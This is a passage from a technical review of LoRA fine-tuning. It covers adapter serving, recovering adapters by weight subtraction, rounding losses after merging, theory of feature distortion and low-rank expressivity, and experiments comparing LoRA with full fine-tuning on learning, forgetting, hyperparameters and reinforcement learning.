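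Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, built a system that keeps all the adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only the ones it currently needs. With rank-8 adapters for Llama-7B on one GPU, it handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Keeping a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter allowed only 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory with 100. Sheng and colleagues also tried merging adapters in and out of a single copy as requests arrived. This was the fastest option with one adapter, but performance declined with more than two because the GPU was underused during each switch. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public web application that served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from one GPU.

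Keeping adapters separate slows the model, and the relative slowdown grows as base models become more efficient. Tran and Yu (2026), in *EpiLoRA*, measured the slowdown from a single rank-64 adapter on an eight-billion-parameter model handling one request at a time in vLLM, a widely used serving program. It was 16% with base weights stored in 16 bits, 26% with 8 bits and 43% with 4 bits. Serving many different adapters can slow the server further. *LoRazor* (2026) reports that vLLM's throughput falls as the number of adapters grows, whereas in most of Sheng and colleagues' tests throughput levelled off at around 100 adapters. The pattern of requests may explain part of this difference, since Sheng and colleagues simulated some adapters being much more popular than others, while *LoRazor* spread requests evenly.

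### Recovering an adapter by subtraction

An operator who stores the adapter separately can inspect it or switch it off. After merging it and discarding A and B, the operator cannot tell from W' alone which part of each weight came from fine-tuning.

Someone who has the original base model can undo the merge. As *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) notes, the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights are exactly (α/r)BA. Subtracting W from W' for every matrix shows which matrices changed and by how much. Each difference has at most r nonzero singular values, so a singular value decomposition also gives the rank of the update and the directions in which it acts. Each difference can then be split into two small factors that work as an adapter.

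These factors will usually differ from the original A and B. For any invertible r × r matrix Q, BQ and Q⁻¹A have the same product as B and A, so the original pair cannot be recovered by subtraction, and neither can α. The model behaves the same way whichever pair is used. Having the right base model matters more, because subtracting a different version gives the adapter's update mixed with every difference between the two base models.

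Someone who has only the merged model can run it and study its activations, but cannot isolate the adapter by subtracting the base weights. An entry of 0.7 in W' might be 0.5 + 0.2 or 0.8 − 0.1, and for any low-rank matrix M, W' − M is an algebraically possible base matrix. Merging gives a secret base model only limited protection, however. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that several merged models made from the same base can be used together to recover it.

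### What rounding does to a merged adapter

Subtracting the base weights from the merged weights returns exactly (α/r)BA only if the merged weights are stored exactly, and in practice they are rounded. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by about 0.4 to 0.8%. The next number above 0.75 is about 0.754, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.75 rounds back to 0.75.

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this loss in a 120-billion-parameter model. Their adapter's median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap to the next representable number, and only 2.6% of the entries changed after rounding. The change that survived had 34% of the trained update's norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). When they merged the same adapter into a release of the model that stores its weights in 8 and 4 bits, 7% survived, and the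 4-bit weights did not change at all.

The change that survived rounding also pointed in a different direction from the trained update. In BF16, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Subtracting the base model from such a release recovers this surviving change, which need not have low rank because rounding acts on each entry separately.

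Sandha and colleagues deliberately made their update unusually small, and larger updates lose less. The share of the update that survived rose from 7% after five training steps to 38% at the end of the run. But the effect also appears in other models. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) merged LoRA adapters into the BF16 weights of two much smaller models, and the results of 48 of their 51 trained checkpoints changed by more than a tolerance they had set in advance. Test results for an unmerged adapter may therefore not hold for the merged model that people download.

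Two methods avoid the mismatch by taking the storage format into account during training. *QA-LoRA* (2023) is for formats in which a group of weights shares one stored offset. Its update adds the same number to every weight in a group, so a user can merge it exactly by changing only the offset. Sandha and colleagues instead round the merged weights at every training step and compute the loss on the rounded model. Training then optimises the part of the update that survives rounding, though no more of the update survives than before. Their BF16 model solved 69.1% of tasks in an agentic coding test, compared with 60.7% for the base model. An ordinary LoRA adapter trained on the same data lost most of its gain after merging.

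## What theory predicts when weights are frozen or free

Freezing a base model saves memory and storage, but it changes what the model learns. Kumar and colleagues proved that, in a simple network, training all the weights can give worse results on unfamiliar data than training only the head. Their proof doesn't cover adapters placed inside the network.

### How full fine-tuning distorts features

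In the network that Kumar and colleagues analyse, the features are a linear function of the input, Bx, and the head v turns them into the prediction vᵀBx. For a training input x with target y, the loss is the squared error (vᵀBx − y)², and its gradient with respect to B is

2(vᵀBx − y)vxᵀ

Multiplying this gradient by a direction u perpendicular to x gives zero, because xᵀu = 0. Every training example contributes a term of this form, so training never changes Bu if u is perpendicular to all the training inputs. An input in such a direction keeps its pretrained features. The features of the training inputs do change, and the head adjusts to those changes. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. It causes errors because the same head must also work on the features that did not change.

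A network with two inputs and one feature is enough to show the effect. Let the pretrained feature be B = (0.6, 0.8) and the true function be w = (1.2, 1.6). Since w is twice B, the feature is perfect apart from its scale. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1.2.

Linear probing keeps B fixed and solves 0.6v = 1.2, which gives v = 2. The model then has vB = (1.2, 1.6), which is exactly w, so it is correct even on the input (0, 1), although the training data contained nothing in that direction.

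Suppose full fine-tuning starts from v = 1 instead of a random head. The first prediction is 0.6, which is too low, so gradient descent raises both v and the first entry of B. The second entry stays at 0.8 because the input's second entry is zero. If the steps are very small, v² and |B|² grow at the same rate, so v² − |B|² keeps its starting value of 1 − 1 = 0. Training ends when the model fits the example, so v and the first entry b must satisfy vb = 1.2 and v² = b² + 0.64, which gives b ≈ 0.96 and v ≈ 1.25.

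This model fits its training example as well as the probed model does, but on (0, 1) it predicts 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.0 instead of 1.6. Starting from v = 0 gives a worse prediction of about 0.81.

Training the head first avoids the problem. Full fine-tuning then starts from v = 2 with no error, so every gradient is zero and B does not change.

### The general result and its assumptions

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks of this kind under several assumptions:

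- The true function depends on k features of the input, and the pretrained features are close to the right ones.
- The training inputs span only part of the input space. In their illustration, inputs have 10,000 numbers, the training data cover about 5,000 dimensions, and there are 100 features.
- The out-of-distribution test data include directions outside that span.
- Training follows the gradient in infinitesimally small steps.

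They also rule out a few special angles between the features and the training data. In the two-number example, the methods would give the same result if B pointed exactly along the training input or exactly perpendicular to it.

As the pretrained features approach perfection, the out-of-distribution error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. This holds throughout training, so stopping early does not help. The proof considers how far the head moves during full fine-tuning. Features outside the training span never change, so the head can be right about them only if it comes close to the true head. A random head usually starts far away, and because of the conserved quantity, a large change in the head comes with a large change in the features inside the span, which causes errors on inputs there. If the head moves less, the model makes errors on inputs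 outside the span.

The comparison reverses on in-distribution data. Kumar and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning has lower error there than training only the head when the pretrained features are imperfect. Full fine-tuning can correct those features, whereas if they stay frozen, there may be no head that fits the training data.

The proof that training the head first prevents feature distortion applies only when the pretrained features are perfect, and in that case linear probing alone already has zero error. The evidence for training the head and then fine-tuning the whole model in practice is therefore mostly experimental.

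### Tests on image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues trained on six image datasets and tested on ten others with shifted data. They trained one model on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects. They trained another on satellite images of North America and tested it on images from Africa and Europe. They used ResNet-50s and, for ImageNet, a vision transformer.

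| Method | Mean in-distribution accuracy | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets, by 18 to 24 points on three of them and by 2.5 to 6 points on the other five. The largest gap was for the model trained on sketches, where probing also scored higher in-distribution, at 89.4% to 84.5%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this training set, with about 20,000 images, may have been too small for full fine-tuning. Some of the 24-point gap may therefore have a cause other than distortion.

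Even when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen using the shifted test data, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted features moved less, as the theory predicts, but only by 11%. In the linear model, features outside the training span would not move at all. Real photographs of unfamiliar animals evidently share many directions with the training photographs. Training the head first reduced both movements to about 0.001.

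Probing lost its advantage when the assumptions did not hold. With features from an older pretraining method, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% lower, full fine-tuning scored 71% on shifted animal photographs and probing scored 66%. Full fine-tuning also did better when the shift was small. On CIFAR-10.1, which its creators collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10, it scored 92.3% and probing scored 82.7%. On a similar remake of ImageNet, it led by 1.8 points. Freezing therefore helps most when pretraining has already produced the features needed for the new data.

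### Why a few parameters can be enough

Inner adapters can supply features that a head cannot, but theory also has to explain why so few parameters are enough.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few trained numbers a task requires. They wrote the full list of a model's weights as

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

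where θ₀ is the pretrained weights and z is a short list of d trained numbers. The function P is a fixed random projection, which spreads each of these numbers over all the weights. With z = 0 the model is the base model. Training can change every weight, but only in d independent directions that the researchers did not choose with the task in mind. They call the smallest d that reaches 90% of full fine-tuning's score the intrinsic dimension of the task.

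For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million parameters, the intrinsic dimension was 207 on the paraphrase test MRPC and 774 on a dataset of 363,000 question pairs, where the model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For BERT-base, the figures were 1,608 and 8,030. Given the base model and the random seed for P, what RoBERTa-Large learned about MRPC fits in a file of less than a kilobyte.

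The 90% threshold is lenient, since a model that reaches 85% with full fine-tuning needs only 76.5%, and both tasks have only two possible answers. But the random projection makes the estimate too high, because fewer, well-chosen directions could probably reach the same accuracy.

Pretraining seems to make these numbers so small. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell throughout pretraining, even though pretraining used none of the tasks' data, and it was higher for harder tasks. Larger models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions, but that comparison used existing models with different pretraining methods, because training a series of sizes would have cost too much.

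Aghajanyan and colleagues derived a bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with √(d/m), where d is the dimension of the trained subspace and m is the number of training examples. For MRPC, with d = 207 and about 3,700 examples, this is about 0.24. With all 355 million parameters in place of d, it would be about 310, which would make the bound useless, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Both figures leave out an unknown constant. The bound applies only to models trained through the projection, and the researchers say that no one had yet proved that ordinary training stays in such a small subspace.

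Their result also does not show that the useful update has low rank. The projection spreads 207 numbers over every entry of every matrix, so the change to a single matrix will usually have full rank. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters, many more than 207, but it can reach a different set of updates. Low intrinsic dimension is therefore compatible with later measurements in which the weight change from full fine-tuning had high rank.

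### What low-rank adapters can represent

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, asked what rank LoRA needs to turn one network into another exactly. They started with a frozen network of L linear layers and a target matrix the same size as the product of those layers. Let E be the target minus that product. If every layer gets an adapter of rank R, the smallest possible error is the (RL + 1)th largest singular value of E, because each layer can correct up to R directions and L layers together can correct up to RL. The match is exact once RL reaches the rank of E.

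In an experiment with two layers of width 16, the error fell almost to zero at rank 8, as the formula predicts for a full-rank difference. A network pretrained on data from the target needed a lower rank.

Zeng and Lee extended the result to networks with nonlinear layers by also training the biases. Large biases keep the inputs to a layer's nonlinear function positive, so the layer acts like a linear one, and a group of frozen layers can then reproduce each layer of the target. A rank equal to the width times the target's depth, divided by the frozen network's depth, is always enough. For a frozen network with 32 layers of width 4,096 and a target with 8 layers, this rank is 1,024.

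At that rank, the adapters have 268 million parameters, while training the target's own weight matrices directly would take 134 million. The adapters are larger because the theorem allows the frozen network to be completely random, so they have to supply everything the target has learned. LoRA can save parameters only when the frozen network is already close enough to the target that the difference between them is low in rank.

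Zeng and Lee's theorem for transformers leads to the same conclusion. It guarantees that adapters of rank half the embedding size, mostly on the attention matrices, can make one model exactly match another of the same size. At width 4,096 that means rank 2,048, and an adapter of this rank has 16.8 million parameters, exactly as many as the matrix it modifies. To make the proof manageable, Zeng and Lee left out skip connections, which real transformers depend on. The theorem covers inner adapters in this simplified transformer, but it does not explain why rank 8 or 16 often works.

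Zeng and Lee compared LoRA with training only the later layers. They proved that if a network's weights are random, training every layer after the first can't make it match even a one-layer target, but LoRA can, with at most twice as many parameters as the target has. Training the later layers fails because they can't undo how the first layer has mixed the inputs. Pretrained first layers are far more useful than random ones, so the difference should be smaller in practice.

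### Whether training finds the low-rank solution

Zeng and Lee prove that suitable adapters exist, but explicitly leave aside whether training would find them or whether they would generalise. Gradient descent could stop at a worse solution, or find one that fits the training data but fails on other data. In their experiments with nonlinear networks, adapters trained by gradient descent did better at low ranks than the ones they constructed for the proof, so their construction is not the best possible. They also report that current training algorithms for LoRA might be suboptimal.

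Most guarantees about training concern the lazy regime, in which the weights move so little that a first-order approximation around their starting values describes the network well. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) summarises two such results. Malladi and colleagues found that LoRA is nearly equivalent to full fine-tuning in this regime. Jang and colleagues showed that with N training examples, a rank of roughly √N or more helps training avoid spurious local minima, which are solutions better than those nearby but worse than others elsewhere.

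√N is about 61 for the 3,700 examples of MRPC and about 600 for the 363,000 question pairs. LoRA often trains successfully at much lower ranks, so the condition is sufficient for good behaviour but apparently not necessary. Thinking Machines Lab gives a separate argument for low ranks in reinforcement learning, based on how little information each training episode supplies.

*Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) models LoRA training as a continuous gradient flow and derives a final loss for each rank, without assuming a particular network architecture. This is the loss that one idealised training process reaches, whereas Zeng and Lee's result describes the best that any process could reach.

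None of these results implies that LoRA should forget less than full fine-tuning. If the two are nearly equivalent in the lazy regime, they should also damage old abilities about equally there. Explaining a difference in forgetting requires a theory of how features change during training.

### When LoRA protects earlier learning

Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues published such a theory in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (September 2026). They study a small network, the student, that learns two tasks in turn. For each task, a fixed network called a teacher generates the correct answers. The student has one hidden layer of 10 units, and each teacher has 5. Each input is a list of 1,000 random numbers. A setting c controls how similar the teachers' features are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

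The student first learns Task 1 by ordinary training. It then learns Task 2, either by changing its first layer freely or by freezing that layer and adding a LoRA adapter. Each task has its own head, and the first head stays frozen during Task 2. Any forgetting of Task 1 must therefore come from changes to the shared features.

With very long inputs, the random fluctuations of training average out, so Marchetta and colleagues can describe the process with a small set of differential equations. The variables are overlaps, which measure how closely the student's units, the adapter's directions and the teachers' units line up. The predicted curves closely match simulations with inputs of 1,000 numbers.

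Early in training, the student's units all learn similar mixtures of the teacher's features. They specialise only after much longer training, when individual units align with individual teacher features. If Task 2 starts before the units specialise, LoRA forgets much less of Task 1 than full fine-tuning and reaches a similar final error on Task 2, though more slowly. If the units have already specialised, LoRA reuses them for Task 2 and forgets as much as full fine-tuning. Freezing the weights does not help in this case because the adapter still changes the units that Task 1 depends on.

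Two choices limit this second result. To reach specialisation in a reasonable time, Marchetta and colleagues started the new Task 2 head with only the five units that Task 1 was also set up to use, which pushes both methods towards overwriting them. LoRA might protect specialised units better if the new head began with unused ones. The researchers also calculated these curves from the equations, without simulations.

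The adapter's starting values matter too. Throughout their paper, Marchetta and colleagues start A at zero and B at nonzero values, the reverse of the usual LoRA initialisation. They argue that the usual initialisation would cause more forgetting, because the first changes would pass through a random matrix A that does not depend on Task 1. The protection against forgetting that they find before specialisation may therefore be weaker in standard LoRA.

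Raising the rank improved learning of Task 2 only until the rank reached about 5, the number of features in the teacher, but forgetting kept growing beyond that. Before specialisation, forgetting was also worst for moderately similar tasks, because unrelated tasks barely interfere and nearly identical tasks can share features.

A low rank limits how many directions an update can have, but not which directions. Marchetta and colleagues tested this by blocking updates to the five units with the largest weights in the Task 1 head, and forgetting fell sharply. When they instead blocked the five least important units, LoRA forgot more than it did with no blocking, because the whole update was then confined to units that were important for Task 1. In the specialised case, where LoRA alone gave no protection, blocking the important units still reduced forgetting.

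They also tried the methods on a ResNet-18 that learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then five more groups of 10. Across the sequence, accuracy on earlier groups fell by an average of 15.9 points with full fine-tuning, 11.9 with rank-8 LoRA and 6.1 with LoRA plus blocking. At every rank they tried, about half of LoRA's update was in the half of the channels that mattered most for the first task, as it would be by chance.

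The ordering of the methods holds in a real image network, though the evidence comes from one architecture and three random seeds. It is unknown whether LoRA's advantage disappears after specialisation in large language models. In the toy model, researchers can detect specialisation by comparing units with the teacher's, but a language model has no known teacher. Marchetta and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to large deep networks.

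### From heads to adapters inside transformers

Kumar and colleagues suggest their theory may help explain why methods such as adapter layers do well on shifted data. However, their theorem shows an advantage only when the pretrained features stay unchanged. An adapter inside the network changes those features, so it could distort them too.

The risk is clearest when a new head trains alongside the adapter, as in Houlsby and colleagues' experiments. A random head gives poor predictions at first, and the gradients that pass back through it change the adapter. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extended the analysis of heads to transformers using the first-order approximation of the lazy regime. Training the head first helps by reducing the remaining error, which drives all later changes, and by making the head's weights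 larger. With a head twice as large, a given change in the output requires about half as much change in the features. The paper's experiments with a transformer on several language datasets supported this analysis. The larger head also made the model's predicted probabilities less accurate, though a simple rescaling of the outputs corrected that.

Tomihari and Sato also extend the analysis to LoRA and argue that it approximates full fine-tuning in a linear model. This gives some theoretical support for training a new head first when a classifier uses inner adapters. The advice matters less for models that generate text, since they usually keep their pretrained output layer and so have no random head. Kumar and colleagues similarly suggest starting image models from a pretrained head where one exists.

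The claim that features outside the training span never change does not hold for ordinary LoRA. In the two-number example with the head fixed at v = 1, LoRA replaces B with (0.6, 0.8) + pa, where the number p starts at zero and the pair a starts at random values. Training on (1, 0) changes only p and the first entry of a, but p multiplies both entries, so the second feature weight changes too. It rises from 0.8 to about 1.33 if a starts at (1, 1), and falls to about 0.27 if a starts at (1, −1). Full fine-tuning with the same fixed head would leave it at 0.8.

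Initializing A randomly gives LoRA an extra way to disturb features that the training data did not involve. These random effects partly cancel at higher ranks. In the first steps of training, their size relative to the intended change is proportional to 1/√r, or about a quarter at rank 16. Marchetta and colleagues remove these effects by starting A at zero, so that it changes only along directions present in the training data.

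The span of the training inputs also means something different inside a transformer, where a layer's inputs are activations for individual tokens. Even a few thousand short texts supply far more activations than the layer's 768 or 4,096 dimensions, so few directions may be completely absent from training, although some will be rare. Kumar and colleagues note that their assumption looks more plausible in the first-order approximation, where the relevant space has one dimension for every weight in the network, but they did not extend their proof to that case.

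## Experiments comparing adapters with full fine-tuning

Theory doesn't settle whether a low-rank adapter trained in the ordinary way performs as well as full fine-tuning, or whether it does less damage to the base model's existing abilities. Researchers can investigate both questions by training the same model on the same data with each method. The two best-known comparisons seem to contradict each other. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) concluded that LoRA at its usual ranks learns substantially less than full fine-tuning. A year later, Thinking Machines Lab concluded that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in most training done after pretraining.

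### Learning code and mathematics

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, to write Python programs and solve mathematical problems. In continued pretraining, they trained it to predict the next token in up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or of web pages containing mathematics. In instruction tuning, they trained it on far smaller datasets of question-and-answer pairs, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, for up to 16 epochs, or complete passes through the data. The LoRA adapters had rank 16, 64 or 256 and covered all the weight matrices inside the transformer layers.

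HumanEval, the test for code, has 164 short programming problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes every supplied check. GSM8K, the test for mathematics, has 1,319 school-level word problems.

| Training data | Test | Best LoRA score (rank 256) | Best full fine-tuning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | HumanEval | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | GSM8K | 0.203 | 0.293 |
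| Code, instruction tuning | HumanEval | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | GSM8K | 0.634 | 0.642 |

In continued pretraining on code, full fine-tuning reached a score of 0.218 after 4 billion tokens, about what LoRA reached after 20 billion. The final gap of 0.039 corresponds to only six or seven of the 164 problems, but full fine-tuning was ahead at all eight amounts of data tested.

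In instruction tuning, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, but lower ranks fell short on code, where rank 16 scored 0.358 and rank 64 scored 0.417 after four epochs. In mathematics, rank 64 came close, at 0.624. Biderman and colleagues suggest that English word problems are closer to the pretraining data, so the adapter has less to change.

To look for a reason in the weights, Biderman and colleagues computed how much full fine-tuning changed each weight matrix during continued pretraining on code. They then counted the singular directions needed to account for 90% of the squared size of each change. This effective rank was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, even at the earliest checkpoint, and it grew with more data. For one attention matrix with 4,096 rows, it was above 1,500. However, the model may not need all those directions. The researchers found that adding small random noise to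 a matrix leaves a similar pattern of singular values, and they point out that a low-rank solution may exist even though full fine-tuning does not usually find it. They did not repeat the analysis for instruction tuning.

The learning rates used in the continued-pretraining experiments may also have put LoRA at a disadvantage. Biderman and colleagues recommend a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. In continued pretraining, however, they used the same rate for both methods on code and a rate only four times higher for LoRA on mathematics. Steps that were too small may explain some of LoRA's deficit at rank 16. They are a less likely explanation at rank 256, because the researchers set the scaling constant α to twice the rank, which makes the early updates of a high-rank adapter larger at any given learning rate.

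### When LoRA keeps up

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on two public datasets, Tulu3 for instruction following and OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. It tried adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. It measured log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

Full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, and the higher the rank, the later this happened. Thinking Machines Lab interprets this as a capacity limit, meaning that an adapter with few parameters can hold only so much information and learns more slowly as it approaches that limit. In a model with one billion parameters, however, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on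 the other.

The choice of matrices mattered more than the number of parameters. Adapters on the attention matrices alone, with rank 256 and 250 million parameters, did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, with rank 128 and 240 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward adapters did not improve results. Biderman and colleagues also found that adapting attention alone gave lower HumanEval scores. Early studies that followed Hu and colleagues in adapting only attention may therefore have underestimated LoRA.

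Thinking Machines Lab offers an explanation based on the first-order approximation of training. A small training step on one example changes the model's prediction on another by an amount proportional to the dot product of their two gradients. This dot product is a sum over all the weights, so the layers with the most weights, which in these models are the feed-forward layers, usually dominate it. LoRA can therefore behave like full fine-tuning early in training only if it is applied to those layers.

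### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Biderman and colleagues | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Instruction datasets of 73 and 103 million tokens, and up to 20 billion tokens of documents | Instruction and reasoning datasets |
| Passes through the instruction data | 1 to 16 | 1 |
| Ranks | 16, 64 and 256 | 1 to 512 |
| Scaling constant α | Twice the rank | 32 at every rank |
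| Measure of learning | Correct programs and answers | Log loss |
| Measure of forgetting | Three general tests | None |

Much of the disagreement is about emphasis. In both studies, high-rank LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning on instruction data, and Thinking Machines Lab accepts that LoRA falls behind on datasets as large as those used in pretraining. The ranks that Biderman and colleagues call standard are lower than the best-performing ranks in either study.

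A rough calculation shows how far adapter capacity can explain the results. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier research in which networks stored about two bits per parameter, and it estimates that a text dataset contains at most about one bit per token. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices in Llama-2-7B's layers has 2.5 million parameters, so a rank-256 adapter has 640 million and can store about 1.3 billion bits. A dataset of 20 billion tokens of code could contain up to 20 billion bits, so LoRA should fall behind full fine-tuning on it, as it did.

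The capacity calculation gives the wrong prediction for instruction tuning on code. The dataset contains at most about 73 million bits, and a rank-64 adapter can hold about 320 million, yet rank 64 scored well below rank 256. Either the adapter cannot use its nominal capacity efficiently, or the training settings suited the higher rank better. Thinking Machines Lab says it cannot yet accurately predict when LoRA will match full fine-tuning.

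Which method performs better can also depend on the measure. Log loss averages over all tokens, many of them easy to predict, whereas one wrong token can make a program fail. If LoRA's loss is higher by 0.005 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token, the probability of any particular 200-token answer is multiplied by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The model may still solve the problem with a different answer, so the effect on a task score is hard to predict.

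In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on both loss and task scores. They used four datasets from customers of their employer, Baseten, which hosts AI models. In one set of runs, they trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, for one epoch on 5,000 examples. Full fine-tuning had a loss equal to or lower than that of rank-64 LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss. In a separate set of longer runs, scored with each customer's own evaluation, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning.

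Loss and task scores also diverged as training continued. The loss on unseen examples was lowest after about two epochs and then rose, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks after eight epochs, while the task scores stayed level or improved. A researcher who judged by loss would stop after two epochs, and one who judged by task scores might continue to eight. (Baseten had built the training data by revising model outputs until they passed the same evaluation, so the task scores are not an independent check on quality.)

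O'Neill and colleagues found a smaller effect of rank than Biderman and colleagues did. The loss at rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher than at rank 64, and raising the rank from 64 to 128 changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. They trained on only 5,000 examples and did not retune the learning rate for each rank, so the plateau at rank 64 may not hold for larger datasets.

### Learning rate and batch size

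A fair comparison needs suitable settings for each method, and the best settings for LoRA differ from those for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab fitted a formula to 14 models and found that LoRA's best learning rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning. In runs of less than about 100 steps, the ratio seemed closer to 15, because LoRA's B matrix starts at zero and takes time to grow. The lab has no adequate theory to explain why the ratio is about ten.

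O'Neill and colleagues found a factor of about 33. They tried learning rates spaced roughly a factor of three apart, so 33 is only about one step on their grid from Thinking Machines Lab's 10. They also lowered the rate gradually during training, while Thinking Machines Lab kept it constant. When O'Neill and colleagues kept LoRA's rate constant, their usual best value gave clearly worse results, so the schedule may explain some of the difference.

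The wrong learning rate can change the conclusion of a comparison. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a test of whether LoRA and full fine-tuning are equivalent, to within two percentage points, at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. With 15 training runs per method, full fine-tuning led by about two points and the result was inconclusive. The researchers then chose new learning rates on separate validation data and repeated the test. LoRA's average rose by 1.88 points to 84.45%, full fine-tuning's fell by 0.56 points to 84.07%, and the methods now counted as equivalent. LoRA's results also became much more consistent between runs.

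Biderman and colleagues found LoRA more sensitive to learning rate than full fine-tuning. In their instruction-tuning tests, LoRA scored below 90% of its best result at every other rate they tried, while full fine-tuning had two or three acceptable alternatives to its best rate. In reinforcement learning, however, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA tolerated a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning.

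Batch size is the number of examples whose gradients are averaged for each training step. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and that raising the rank did not help. It suspects that LoRA's matrix product BA is harder to optimise than a single matrix W. This may matter little in practice, since both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches.

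Batch sizes can also be too small. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematical examples and searched for the best learning rate at each batch size. Accuracy varied by more than ten points between batch sizes and peaked at an intermediate size. The best batch size depended on the amount of data, but hardly at all on the rank or model size. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model reached about 20% accuracy at batch sizes up to 128, but its best achievable accuracy declined from 256 upwards.

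Neither of these papers tests whether full fine-tuning suffers as much, but Lee and Lee show how batch size can mislead researchers. PiSSA and MiLoRA are variants of LoRA that start from opposite parts of the base matrix, and their creators had reported that each beat ordinary LoRA. Lee and Lee found that PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, the same sizes their creators had used. When each method used its best batch size, ordinary LoRA beat both.

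### Reinforcement learning and the information argument

The strongest result in favour of small adapters comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a mathematical problem, and a program rewards the correct ones. A policy-gradient algorithm then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. LoRA with rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the experiment.

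The laboratory had expected this because each answer supplies so little information. In the simplest algorithm, the update from one answer is

G = S × Adv

where S is the gradient of the log-probability of the answer, and Adv, the advantage, states how far its reward was above or below the average. The model wrote the answer itself, so S says nothing new about which answers are correct. That information comes only from the reward, and a mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit. With about 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each, the whole run supplies at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about three million parameters, nearly ten times as many. Supervised training supplies roughly one bit per token instead, or about a thousand times more for texts of that length.

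The figure of 320,000 is a generous upper limit. If the model solves 90% of the problems, each mark carries 0.47 bits on average. If it solves all or none of them, the marks carry no information. Subtracting a group's average reward adds no information, because the program computes that average from the same 32 marks.

The count is sound, but it does not prove that rank 1 is enough. Someone with the base model, the problems, the training program and its random seeds could in principle replay the entire run from the list of 320,000 marks. The same is true of a full fine-tuning run, whose weight difference may have a high rank. So both final models have a short description, but it need not take the form of a rank-1 change to each matrix, and training might not find a rank-1 solution even if one exists. The intrinsic dimensions that Aghajanyan and colleagues measured have the same limitation.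 The evidence that rank 1 works comes from the experiment, and the information argument makes the result less surprising.

Thinking Machines Lab says the limit of one bit per answer may apply only to policy-gradient algorithms. Other kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model also learns to predict its observations, could extract much more information. The lab also predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million answers, but it did not run that experiment. Its largest test used Qwen3-8B and a bigger set of problems, and adapters of different ranks progressed almost identically to full fine-tuning.

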